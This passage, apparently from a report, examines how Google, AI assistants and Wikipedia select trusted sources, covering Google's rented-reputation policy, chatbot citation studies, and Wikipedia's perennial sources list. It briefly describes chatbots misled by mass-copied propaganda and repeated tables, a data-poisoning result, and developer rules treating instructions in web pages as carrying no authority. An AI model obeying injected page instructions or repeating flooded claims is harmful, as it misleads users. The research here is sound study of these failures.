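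It is also unclear from the names who qualified or how. An employee could have entered a list of county election offices by hand, or software could have applied the label automatically. The leak is therefore good evidence that Google could record such a status, but weak evidence that the label decided what voters saw.

A label of this kind could help someone searching for a polling place on election day find the local election office rather than a convincing imitation. But if Google did rank labelled sites higher, an office it had failed to label had no public list to check and no obvious way to appeal.

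Schwartz (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Google releases new search ranking transparency hub*, that Google has since launched a site covering its ranking systems, notice timelines and structured ways to send feedback.

### Trusted sites that rent out their reputation

Once a search engine trusts a domain, space on it becomes valuable. A seller of weight-loss pills would need years to build a respected website, but it can pay the owner of one to publish its page. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining site reputation abuse*, cites one practitioner's estimate of $600 to more than $2,000 per placement, depending on the site. Marketers call this parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). It works because Google's systems generally start by treating a new page as about as good as the rest of its domain. The practice is also a mild form of capture, since an outside company controls part of a trusted source.

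In March 2024, Google banned publishing third-party content on an established site mainly to exploit the site's ranking signals, and it began enforcing the policy that May. Google's examples include sponsored reviews of payday loans on an educational site and a page about the "best casinos" on a medical site. The policy generally allows news agency reports, forums and opinion columns.

A human reviewer examines a suspect section. According to Rijo, the reviewer considers the quality of the pages, who wrote them, whether they fit the rest of the site and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. If the reviewer finds a violation, Google imposes a "manual action", which lowers that section in the results or removes it without affecting the rest of the site. Google notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration.

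Within a day of the policy taking effect, coupon sections on the sites of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking. Forbes and the Wall Street Journal had already blocked theirs from search. In September 2024 Forbes Advisor, which publishes financial product reviews, also began to lose visibility. An analyst counted 1.7 million queries for which it ranked lower or had disappeared, though Google has not confirmed a manual action in that case.

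Site owners looked for ways around the penalty. Google warned in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that moving a penalised section to another folder or subdomain of the same site doesn't solve the problem and may lead to broader action. Moving it to a different established site clears the first owner, but the new host may violate the same policy.

The policy is hard to apply fairly because it depends on judging the publisher's motive. A newspaper's coupon page may be accurate and useful and still violate the policy if the newspaper published it mainly for the ranking advantage. Publishers reply that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, for which a shop pays a commission on sales, are a normal way to fund journalism. Google answers that the page didn't earn the trust it benefits from, which can be true even if the page is a normal way to fund journalism.

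An AI agent's domain filter has no comparable safeguard, so an allowlist entry for a newspaper usually admits the sections it has rented out.

### The European Commission steps in

The German media company ActMeraki complained about the policy in April 2025, and other European publishers' groups raised similar concerns, according to The Current. In November the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts how the largest technology companies treat businesses that depend on them. Tech Policy Press explains that the relevant articles of the law require Google to rank sites and give businesses access to its search engine on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission feared the policy interfered with a legitimate way for publishers to earn money.

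Google called the investigation misguided and without merit. Its chief scientist for search, Pandu Nayak, described the deals as "a pay-to-play scheme designed to fool our ranking systems and users". But a breach of the DMA can cost a company up to 10% of its annual global turnover, and by May 2026 Google had offered changes. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) noted that the full proposal was not public.

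The final version came on 28 August 2026. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks independently. The penalty still applies everywhere else. Eligible site owners can also take a dispute to mediation after asking for reconsideration. Search Engine Journal reports that Google also shortened its list of examples of abuse and noted that it may not act in every such case.

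Rijo (2026) explains in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that a penalty pushes a page below the position it would otherwise have, while separation removes the help it was getting from its host. A poor casino page on a university site could fall in the rankings either way, but a useful coupon page might keep a good position after separation and lose it under a penalty.

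Separation seems the fairer remedy in principle, since each section is ranked on its own merits, whatever the publisher's motive was. But Google says only that it "may" separate a section, and gives no timetable, so spam could keep benefiting from its host site's reputation in Europe for some time. Researchers could measure this by tracking the rankings of penalised pages from Berlin and Boston, because the same page can now rank differently in each city. They would have to allow for the ordinary differences between German and American results, for example by also tracking similar pages that Google had not penalised.

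The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming "the repeal of this policy", whereas Google says it remains committed to the policy and has adjusted how it enforces it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, is closer to Google's account, describing a change in mechanism but not in principle.

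The Commission said in August that it would monitor whether the new approach complies with the DMA. Its 12-month target for finishing the investigation passed in November 2026, and it has apparently neither fined Google nor formally closed the case.

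## How AI companies and their models choose sources when no list is set

An AI assistant with no list of trusted sources still draws on a limited part of the web. The model can cite a page only if its search system has indexed the page, the publisher allows access and the search ranking places the page near the top. Together these steps limit its sources much as a list would, but there is no written list for outsiders to inspect.

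In October and November 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, gave four AI tools 100 randomly generated news queries and analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. The figures below come from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) and Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026).

| Tool | Most-cited news brand | That brand's share of news citations | Answers that cited the BBC |
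|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |

Google's AI Overviews cited the BBC, which IPPR describes as the UK's most popular and trusted news outlet, in half of their answers, while Google's Gemini never cited it. Access rules probably explain this difference, since the BBC's reputation can't. At the time, a publisher could keep its articles out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but opting out of AI Overviews also meant losing visibility in Search.

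The sample was small, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries. IPPR also warned that the cited sources "can change overnight".

### Pages an assistant cannot reach

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting in which ChatGPT searches only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or stored. A page may be missing because it requires a login, depends on scripts, is new or rarely visited, or belongs to a site that blocks OpenAI's crawler, the software that collects pages. OpenAI sets no deadline for refreshing any given page. A small specialist site can therefore be missing from the index or out of date there, even if nobody has judged it unreliable.

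Publishers usually block crawlers with a file called robots.txt, which asks crawlers to avoid certain pages but can't force them to. The BBC blocks Perplexity's crawler, yet the BBC was Perplexity's most-cited news source in IPPR's test. Tobitt reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accused Perplexity of getting around such blocks with undeclared crawlers. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt and had changed its agreements with outside crawling firms so that they would too.

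Some publishers that have licensed their articles to Meta still block its crawler and send the articles directly to Meta's servers, according to Digiday, so a block doesn't necessarily mean that a publisher is withholding its work.

Chatbots may also give users the facts a publisher reported without citing that publisher. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots in February 2026. The questions came from BBC reports in six languages, usually less than a day old. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Claude still got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 85%, because other outlets had published the same facts.

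Paywalls had a similarly small effect in a Canadian test of 140 articles. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) found that four assistants covered the content of paywalled articles in 64% of cases, compared with 70% for free articles. They often got the paywalled content from a free version elsewhere. The assistants linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of answers but named a Canadian outlet in the text of only 28%.

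Blocking therefore hurts the publisher more than the reader when a story is widely reported. Readers lose more when only one local newspaper covered an event, such as a village accident. Suzgun and colleagues found that failed searches were concentrated in local details of this kind, which no other outlet could supply.

### Whether licensed publishers get more citations

AI companies had signed about 280 content licensing deals with rights holders of all kinds by April 2026, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Press Gazette's *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* reports that the newspaper Le Monde lets OpenAI use its articles both for training and in ChatGPT's answers. If such a deal also leads a model to cite the publisher more often, the contract is influencing which sources the model chooses when no list is set.

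The most suggestive evidence concerns the German company Axel Springer, which publishes Welt and Bild and has a deal with OpenAI. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with the programming interface that developers use. The Decoder reports that, across more than 24,000 answers, Welt and Bild received about 13% of all references on the website and 2% through the programming interface. Welt ranked first on the website and 61st through the interface.

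However, the two versions differ in more than their treatment of licensed publishers. German public broadcasters also made up a larger share of sources on the website, at 34.6% against 12.2%. Their share was nearly three times as large there, while Axel Springer's was more than six times as large, so a general preference for large outlets accounts for only part of the difference.

The think tank Agora later ran a test of 675 prompts about German news, and ChatGPT again favoured Welt. It cited Welt more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined, according to Fink & Fuchs' *The New Gatekeepers*. Agora suggested the licence as one possible reason.

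Larger datasets show why such comparisons can mislead. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) covered 129.3 million citations from June 2026. On ChatGPT, a cited news page from a publisher with an OpenAI deal received 48% more citations than one from an unlicensed publisher. The same group's advantage across all seven AI platforms in the study was nearly as large, at 46%, so OpenAI had apparently signed publishers that every assistant cites often. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* supports that reading, since seven of the ten most-cited news sites in its data were OpenAI partners.

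Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI are more informative. Their pages received 112% more citations than unlicensed pages on ChatGPT and 45% more on the other platforms. Dividing one ratio by the other removes their general popularity:

2.12 / 1.45 ≈ 1.46

This leaves an advantage of about 46% that is specific to ChatGPT. The licence may be the cause, but OpenAI may instead have sought deals with publishers its search already favoured, or unlicensed publishers may block OpenAI's crawler more often than other companies' crawlers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell services to marketers who want AI citations, say their data show association rather than causation.

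The Guardian's citation rates complicate the case that licensing deals lead models to cite a publisher more often. The newspaper has a deal with OpenAI, but in IPPR's test Gemini cited it in 53% of answers, nearly as often as ChatGPT did. In March 2026, BuzzStream counted only one confirmed Google partner, the Associated Press, and found no AP citations in its Gemini data.

No one has shown that a licence causes more citations. A convincing test would compare publishers that sign with similar publishers that don't, for several weeks before and after the signing, and record when each one imposes or lifts a block. OpenAI could answer this sooner by disclosing whether its ranking uses licence status.

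### How concentrated the citations are

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of each owner's squared percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one owner scores 10,000 on the index, and one with five equal owners scores 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal owners that would produce it.

Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, calculated the index for news websites in 77 countries. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median was 1,715, which is equivalent to 5.8 owners with equal shares. Citations by AI systems were 1.11 to 1.79 times as concentrated by owner as visits to the sites. If those ratios applied to the median country, its citations would be equivalent to 3.3 to 5.3 owners with equal shares.

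Part of that gap may arise because most of the citation counts came from general questions that Google suggests to its users, while many people visit a news site for the day's headlines. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen (2026) similarly found from IPPR's figures that the four tools' citations were far more concentrated than British online news use had been in 2017, whether people went directly to sites or used search or social media. He cautioned that the 2017 data tracked real users, whereas IPPR wrote prompts.

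Whether concentration is a fault depends on which sources gain. The two-site allowlist in the neurology experiment was more concentrated than any of these assistants, and it improved the answers. Carragher's results are less reassuring, because AI systems were more likely to cite a country's state-controlled media when the prompt was in that country's language.

The selection also changes with the subject. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer on politics, health and the environment. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that on commercial queries, ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer, and 64% of its citations went to the websites of the companies offering the products or services. Gemini cited 10.1 pages per answer, and 83% of its citations went to third parties, including 13% to Reddit. Someone choosing software may therefore get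 the vendor's claims from ChatGPT and forum comments from Gemini.

Even when AI models cite news publishers, the pages they cite often aren't news. In OtterlyAI and PressRanger's data, 38.1% of citations to licensed publishers went to best-of and top lists, and only 5.1% went to dated news articles. The most-cited pages included insurance guides from Forbes Advisor, which had lost visibility in Google's results after the crackdown on rented reputations.

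Google's Preferred Sources feature gives users some influence over the selection by letting them mark sites they want to see more often in Top Stories, the news box in its search results. Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and its conversational AI Mode in May 2026, and any site with fresh content qualifies, according to PPC Land's *Google brings Preferred Sources into AI Overviews and AI Mode today* (2026). By then, users had selected 345,000 different sites, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search*. Marking a site makes it more prominent but doesn't exclude others. Because users can prefer a site that is often wrong, their selections measure loyalty rather than reliability.

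### Most errors arise before the model weighs anything

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked four assistants' answers to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini performed worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

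In their later test, Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 wrong answers by where the error began. In 38.8%, the search had found no adequate source. In another 32.7%, it had found a relevant source that gave different details from the BBC report. The model had found the right source but misread it in only 3.3%.

Many of these errors would have happened even if the models had judged credibility better. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service gave 7%, while English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%, and the models based their answers on those reports. Accuracy was lowest on questions in Hindi, at 79%, and when answering them the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet.

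The classification has the same weakness as the neurology experiment, because a single publisher supplied both the questions and the correct answers. The three AI models that classified the errors also disagreed often, with all three giving the same label in only 54.5% of cases. Even if some labels are wrong, misreading was rare enough that better search would probably help more than better reading.

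### Which source a model believes

When a search returns conflicting pages, the model has to choose between them. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer asked ChatGPT to rate the credibility of news sites. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those of human experts, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. When they later tested nine models, the models' ratings had an average correlation of about 0.50 with the experts' ratings, but about 0.79 with one another's. A second model asked to check the first one's rating may therefore make the same mistake.

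A model may also use sources in ways that don't match how it rates them. In 2024 Alexander Wan and colleagues gave models conflicting web pages and found that the models favoured pages that closely matched the question. They largely ignored signs of quality that people look for, such as scientific references.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source by inventing both the facts and the publishers. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about, for example, a fictional person's date of birth. Each model chose an answer first without source names and then with them. The source preference is the change in the probability of answer A:

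source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

If naming a government register as the source of A raises A's probability from 50% to 65%, the preference for the register is 15 percentage points. The facts were fictional, so the models could not rely on memory.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking resembles the one many curators would choose, but it gives established sources an advantage before the model examines their evidence.

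Repeating a table overturned the models' ranking of sources. When a social media account's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table, although the second copy added no information. The repetition shifted their preferences by 30 points on average. When the table appeared only once but named two accounts that agreed, preferences shifted by only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table.

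A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, because agreement counts as evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose that a government register is right 95% of the time and a social media account 70%, and that one of two conflicting dates must be true. If n independent accounts contradict the register, the odds in favour of the register's date are

(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.70 / 0.30)ⁿ

With one account against it, the odds that the register is right are about 8 to 1. With three, they fall to 1.5 to 1, and with four, the accounts are more likely to be right. But if three of the four copied the first, the four count as one and the odds are still 8 to 1. Web pages seldom show who copied whom, so this calculation is much harder in practice.

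Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Additional training combined with a similar instruction worked better, cutting the effect of repetition in one small Gemma model by up to 79%.

These models were small or medium-sized and had to pick an option without reasoning first, so current commercial models may resist repetition better. Still, the experiment showed that a model's stated standards don't reliably predict its behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model favoured one source when the facts conflicted but chose the other when asked directly which was more credible.

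### Flooding the web with copies

People can try to influence an assistant by publishing the same claim on many sites. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages.

Studies disagree about how well the Pravda network's flooding works on chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. The chatbots usually described those sites as unverified or disputed.

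The choice of questions could explain much of the difference. NewsGuard started from claims it already knew the network had promoted. Alyukov and colleagues argued that the references came mostly from data voids, topics with few reliable pages. Mass-copied articles face little competition on those topics, but on a major news story they have to outrank hundreds of ordinary reports.

The German studies fit that explanation. When asked on its website for a wider range of sources, ChatGPT listed nearly twice as many sites but also gave more links to partisan and propaganda outlets, including news-pravda.com, according to The Decoder. Fink & Fuchs reports that Agora found Claude repeatedly cited the network without distinguishing it from legitimate news organisations. Both results show that the sites can get past search and the model's own judgement, though neither shows how many readers came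 to believe a false claim.

Flooding may not be necessary, since a short addition to one much-used Reddit thread or Wikipedia article could be enough in the poisoning experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish general rules for their models' behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to use judgement about what it reads. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to treat web pages and other tool results as information, and any instructions in them as having no authority.

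OpenAI's rule mainly addresses security. It should stop a model from following instructions on a web page to recommend a certain product, but it doesn't help the model decide whether the page's praise for the product is true. Anthropic's rule addresses reliability but leaves Claude to work out which websites are unreliable. Neither document contained a list of approved sites, so in practice the choice of sources depends on training and search, which outsiders can observe only through audits.

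### When a model's own weighing can replace a list

For widely reported events, a list of trusted sources adds little. Many outlets report an election result, so a model that picks any competent one will get it right. Four of the six systems tested by Suzgun and colleagues answered more than 90% of same-day news questions correctly with no list, although the questions were multiple choice, which made them easier. Restricting such a system to a few newspapers could make it miss local stories.

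A list is more useful when an answer has to come from a particular authority. A court filing needs to cite the binding case, and a hospital may require the current edition of its own guideline. A model that prefers popular or official-looking sources won't reliably find these documents, even if it handles ordinary questions well.

Models are least dependable on obscure subjects where somebody has a motive to mislead, such as a little-known supplement or a rumour about a minor official. All the search results may come from one seller or one propaganda network, so the model has no reliable source to compare them with. An allowlist would exclude those pages and often leave the model with no answer, which is better than a confident answer based on copies of one source's claims.

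A short blocklist is a sensible compromise for general-purpose assistants. Excluding the known Pravda sites would remove almost no useful coverage, and the model could still use the rest of the web. But someone would have to keep adding the network's new domains, and the list would not stop the model from repeating a false claim it found on Reddit.

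## Wikipedia's public list of reliable and unreliable sources

AI companies seldom explain how their models choose sources, but the volunteers who write the English-language Wikipedia debate sources in public and record the results in a table. They call it the perennial sources list because it covers sources that are discussed repeatedly. The list began in 2018 and covered 356 web domains by September 2021, according to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023).

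On Wikipedia, whoever joins the discussion about a source decides its rating, whereas commercial raters such as NewsGuard pay staff to judge news sites. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, says it does not intervene in the ratings.

### From a complaint to a rating

A Wikipedia editor, meaning anyone who changes an article, can ask about an unfamiliar website on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public discussion page where others post examples of the site's errors or corrections. For a more formal decision, an editor can ask the whole community a set question through a request for comment (RfC). An experienced editor later closes the RfC with a written summary of the consensus. The summary is supposed to reflect how well the arguments fit Wikipedia's policies, not just how many people took each side.

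To be added to Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* page, a source needs either one uninterrupted request for comment on the noticeboard or two significant discussions. A discussion needs only two participants to count as significant if the source's name is in the heading, and three otherwise. In principle, the same two people could therefore get a newspaper onto the list by discussing it twice. Any editor can write or revise an entry, provided it only summarises what the discussions concluded.

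| Category | What editors may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it within its areas of expertise | Agence France-Presse |
| No consensus, or additional considerations | Decide case by case | Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state-run news agency, on general topics |
| Generally unreliable | Look for something better, and never cite it about a living person | AlterNet |
| Deprecated | Cite it only in special cases, such as for its own views | Daily Mail |
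| Blacklisted | Nothing, because software rejects the link unless someone has exempted it | Natural News |

In 2021, the two lowest categories held only 54 of the 356 domains. Editors blacklist a site mainly because people keep spamming links to it, so blacklisting is not simply a harsher verdict on accuracy than deprecation.

According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, if an account less than seven days old cites a deprecated source, a program usually removes the link. An established editor usually sees a warning but can dismiss it, and the software tags the edit so that others can find it. The source also stops counting as evidence that a subject deserves its own article.

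To reverse the outcome of an RfC, editors normally need a newer RfC, ideally with new evidence or a new argument. Repeatedly reopening a recent decision can count as disruption. In 2019, for example, editors deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine along with a batch of sources linked to Russian disinformation, and it was blacklisted. In 2020 someone pointed out that nobody had discussed the channel individually. Editors took it off the blacklist and, after further discussion, rated it "generally unreliable".

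### The Daily Mail

The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, was the first source that editors formally deprecated. In a request for comment that ended on 8 February 2017, they concluded that the paper had a "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Editors who opposed the decision had argued that the paper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. The closing summary mentioned its older articles as a possible exception.

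The British press covered the decision heavily. The Times suspected that editors disliked the Mail's opinions more than they cared about its accuracy. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, defended the editors and said the Mail ran stories that "simply aren't true". Others challenged the decision in a second RfC, which upheld it in 2019. The deprecation covers the MailOnline website but not the Mail on Sunday, which editors deprecated in a separate RfC in November 2020.

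Wikipedia editors can still cite the Daily Mail for what the paper itself has said, and they are supposed to review old citations one by one instead of deleting them all. They therefore reject the word "ban," which headlines used for the 2017 decision. For new information, however, one rule comes close to a ban, because it lets editors assume that a claim is false if it appears in a deprecated source and in no better one.

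### What software loses when it reads only the rating

The list is an index of past arguments about sources, and each entry links to the discussions behind it. Wikipedia's editors describe it as neither a set of pre-approved sources nor a set of banned ones. An AI developer could copy the domains and ratings into a search filter in minutes, but the filter would omit most of the qualifications.

The list would have very poor coverage as an allowlist. Editors add a source only after people have questioned it, so an excellent medical journal that nobody has doubted may be missing. By March 2022, only about 20% of Wikipedia articles cited any source on the list, good or bad. A source's absence from the list doesn't show that it is reliable, either. In a thread on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 426* (2024), an editor complained that newcomers were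 calling a history website reliable simply because it wasn't listed.

A single rating per domain also hides differences within a site. Editors rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when it changed owners. They have no consensus on the next two years, and rate it as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. A filter for cnet.com would treat all three periods alike. Editors also warn that sponsored articles on good sites are designed to look reliable, the same problem Google had with rented sections of newspapers.

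Some low ratings reflect how a site publishes rather than what an individual page contains. Editors rate arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, as generally unreliable because its papers may not have gone through peer review, though they make an exception for papers by established experts. A filter that removed everything rated generally unreliable would cut an agent off from much of the newest AI research.

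The deprecated and blacklisted sites would make a more sensible blocklist, since editors have few uses for them. But an agent that blocked them couldn't open the Daily Mail to check what the paper said about its own deprecation. It would also allow many equally bad sites, because editors don't spend time deprecating sources that hardly anyone tries to cite.

Some scripts on Wikipedia already use lists of this kind. On Wikipedia's perennial sources talk page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*, an editor described a longer guide in which one volunteer had sorted previously discussed sources into three tiers, based on their own reading of the discussions. Other editors had "uncritically" built those judgements into scripts that filter sources, although the volunteer had never intended this and the community had not decided on it.

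### Whether the list improved citations

Baigutanova and colleagues measured what happened to bad sources before and after the list began. For each version of an article they calculated

reference risk = citations to deprecated or blacklisted sources / all citations

They did this for 20,000 random articles and the 10,000 most-viewed ones from 2010 to 2020. The average risk stayed below 1% throughout. In the random articles it began to fall in 2018, the year the list started. In the most-viewed articles it had been falling since 2016, so the list can't have started that decline.

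The team also measured how long citations to risky sources lasted before somebody removed them. The median was 146 days in the year before editors classified a source as deprecated or blacklisted, and 45 days in the year after. A quarter of the citations lasted more than 248 days before classification, and a quarter lasted more than 176 days after it.

A before-and-after comparison like this one shows that editors removed citations faster around the time of the rating, but not that the rating was the cause. Editors usually classify a source because they have just noticed how often people cite it, and that attention would probably lead them to remove citations even without a list. Software that warns editors or reverts their links also often starts running at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the public label from that of enforcement.

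Some evidence in the same paper suggests that the list itself reduced citations of risky domains. The share of articles citing at least one of the 54 risky domains fell from 0.95% before the list to 0.17% in 2022. Over the same period, the share citing any of 791 sites on an outside list of misleading and satirical news stayed at 0.65%. If editors had become stricter about all bad sources, both shares should have fallen. The comparison is rough, though, because the outside list contained different kinds of site, and editors may have had good reasons to keep some of those citations, for example in articles about the sites themselves.

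A better comparison group would be sources that editors discussed at similar length without agreeing to deprecate them. If citations to those sources lasted as long as before while citations to deprecated sources disappeared quickly, the rating would be a likelier explanation than editors' attention.

The study has the same problem as the neurology experiment, in that the list also served as the answer key. The study counted a citation to a terrible website as safe if nobody had discussed the site, so Baigutanova and colleagues call their risk figures a lower bound. They didn't check whether the cited pages supported the claims. They also left the Daily Mail and The Sun out of the main survival result because editors had disputed their status several times. The result is therefore least informative about the most contested sources. Three of the seven authors worked for the Wikimedia Foundation.

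Experienced editors may influence newcomers' choice of sources as much as the list does. Newcomers who had worked on the same article on the same day as an experienced editor later added fewer risky references than similar newcomers who had not.

### Languages without a list

The perennial sources list applies only to the English edition, and Wikipedia has more than 300 others. In 2022 an EU unit that tracks disinformation found that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions were citing pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted.

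In 2024 Jacopo D'Ignazi and colleagues tried to estimate reliability from editing records instead of discussions. Their model learns which editing patterns, such as how many articles cite a domain and how long the citations last, go with sources of known reliability. It doesn't use the articles' text, so it can work in any language. It scored about 0.80 on F1, averaged over reliable and unreliable sources, in English and other editions with plenty of data. The score was about 0.65 in medium-sized editions and varied in small ones. How long a domain's citations lasted was among the best predictors everywhere.

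The method assumes that editors remove bad sources, but in a small edition a citation may last for years because nobody has looked at it. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) compared 80 English articles with 20 Arabic ones and found that Arabic editors undid each other's changes less often and debated less. A citation's survival is therefore probably weaker evidence of quality in Arabic than in English. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media. A model that treats long-lasting citations as a good sign could rate those outlets highly because the edition's editors accept them.

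### The charge of political bias

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales and later became one of its fiercest critics, wants to get rid of the list. In *Abolish source blacklists*, the third of his Nine Theses for reforming the site, he points out that editors rate The New York Times, CNN and the left-wing magazine Mother Jones as generally reliable. They rate the New York Post and much of Fox News as generally unreliable, and have deprecated Breitbart.

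He argues that, as a result, Wikipedia omits conservative opinion, some religious scholarship, and true stories that only conservative outlets report, and that conservative editors have left in disgust. He would move the list to its original author's personal pages, let editors cite far more sources, and have them attribute controversial claims to whoever made them.

Defenders of Wikipedia's perennial sources list can point to left-wing sites with low ratings. Editors deprecated Occupy Democrats in 2018, "à la the Daily Mail", and have also deprecated The Grayzone. They rate two conservative British newspapers, The Times and The Daily Telegraph, "generally reliable". Fox News kept that rating for a decade after its first major discussion in 2010, and editors downgraded it in stages, only on politics and science.

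Neither set of examples settles whether the editors are biased, because a lopsided list could also reflect real differences in accuracy between outlets. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of factual claims from outlets on both sides, remove the outlets' names, and have a politically mixed panel check the claims. If conservative outlets had lower ratings than left-wing outlets with the same error rate, Sanger would have a strong case.

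His complaint about omitted stories is harder to dismiss. He lists several that he says mainstream outlets later conceded, including the one about Hunter Biden's laptop. Editors may presume a story is false if only a deprecated source has reported it, so Wikipedia is likely to be late in covering such stories when they are true. But his list leaves out stories that didn't prove true, so it can't show whether the rule prevents enough errors to justify the delay.

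Some evidence also supports the claim that editors left. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found in 2023 that, as Wikipedia took a firmer line on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, editors in what he called the "pro-fringe camp", in which he included those more supportive of conservatism, became discontented and left. If they leave, fewer people remain to defend the sources they trust in later discussions, and the community's consensus can reinforce itself.

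In June 2026 editors banned Sanger indefinitely. Bandler (2026) reported in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* that they accused him of recruiting supporters outside the site for a proposed project on intellectual diversity, an accusation he denies. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), the long-time editor Britta Gustafson wrote that the project itself was allowed, and that the rule against recruiting stops people from packing a discussion with allies. An open process needs some protection of this kind, because otherwise any company with a mailing list could recruit people to improve its own rating. But the rule also makes it harder for critics to change a community they believe has already driven out people like them.

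In August 2025 two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, sent the Wikimedia Foundation a letter demanding information about alleged bias. In October Senator Ted Cruz sent a letter objecting to the list itself. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus 'Bias' Complaints* (2025) argued that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions and that the House demand threatened editors' anonymity. Anonymity lets volunteers rate powerful organisations with less fear of retaliation, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether those volunteers have a conflict of interest.

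In 2024, 120 Wikipedia editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but still generally reliable on extremism in the United States. The decision stood despite criticism from more than 40 Jewish organisations, and the Wikimedia Foundation declined to overrule it.

### Few voices and old ratings

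Most entries don't get 120 participants. In December 2024 an editor asked on the list's talk page why the German tabloid Bild was rated "unreliable" after only three discussions, with few contributors and no request for comment (RfC). Others replied that the German Press Council had reprimanded Bild's publications 26 times in 2021. He answered that breaches of privacy aren't evidence of inaccuracy. The day after he first asked, one of his opponents opened an RfC. An outsider could hardly have gotten a private company's list reviewed so quickly, but until then only a handful of people had decided Bild's low rating.

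The editors who take part in noticeboard discussions are unlikely to be typical of Wikipedia's readers. Baker and Al Sawadi examined 800 cases of an active editor working on an article. In 14.2% of cases, the editor publicly identified as female, though many editors don't state their gender, so the true share of women may be higher. In 67.9%, the editor lived in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan, according to the available data. Small groups sometimes dominated disputes over controversial articles. These figures cover article editing rather than noticeboard discussions, but both draw on the same volunteers.

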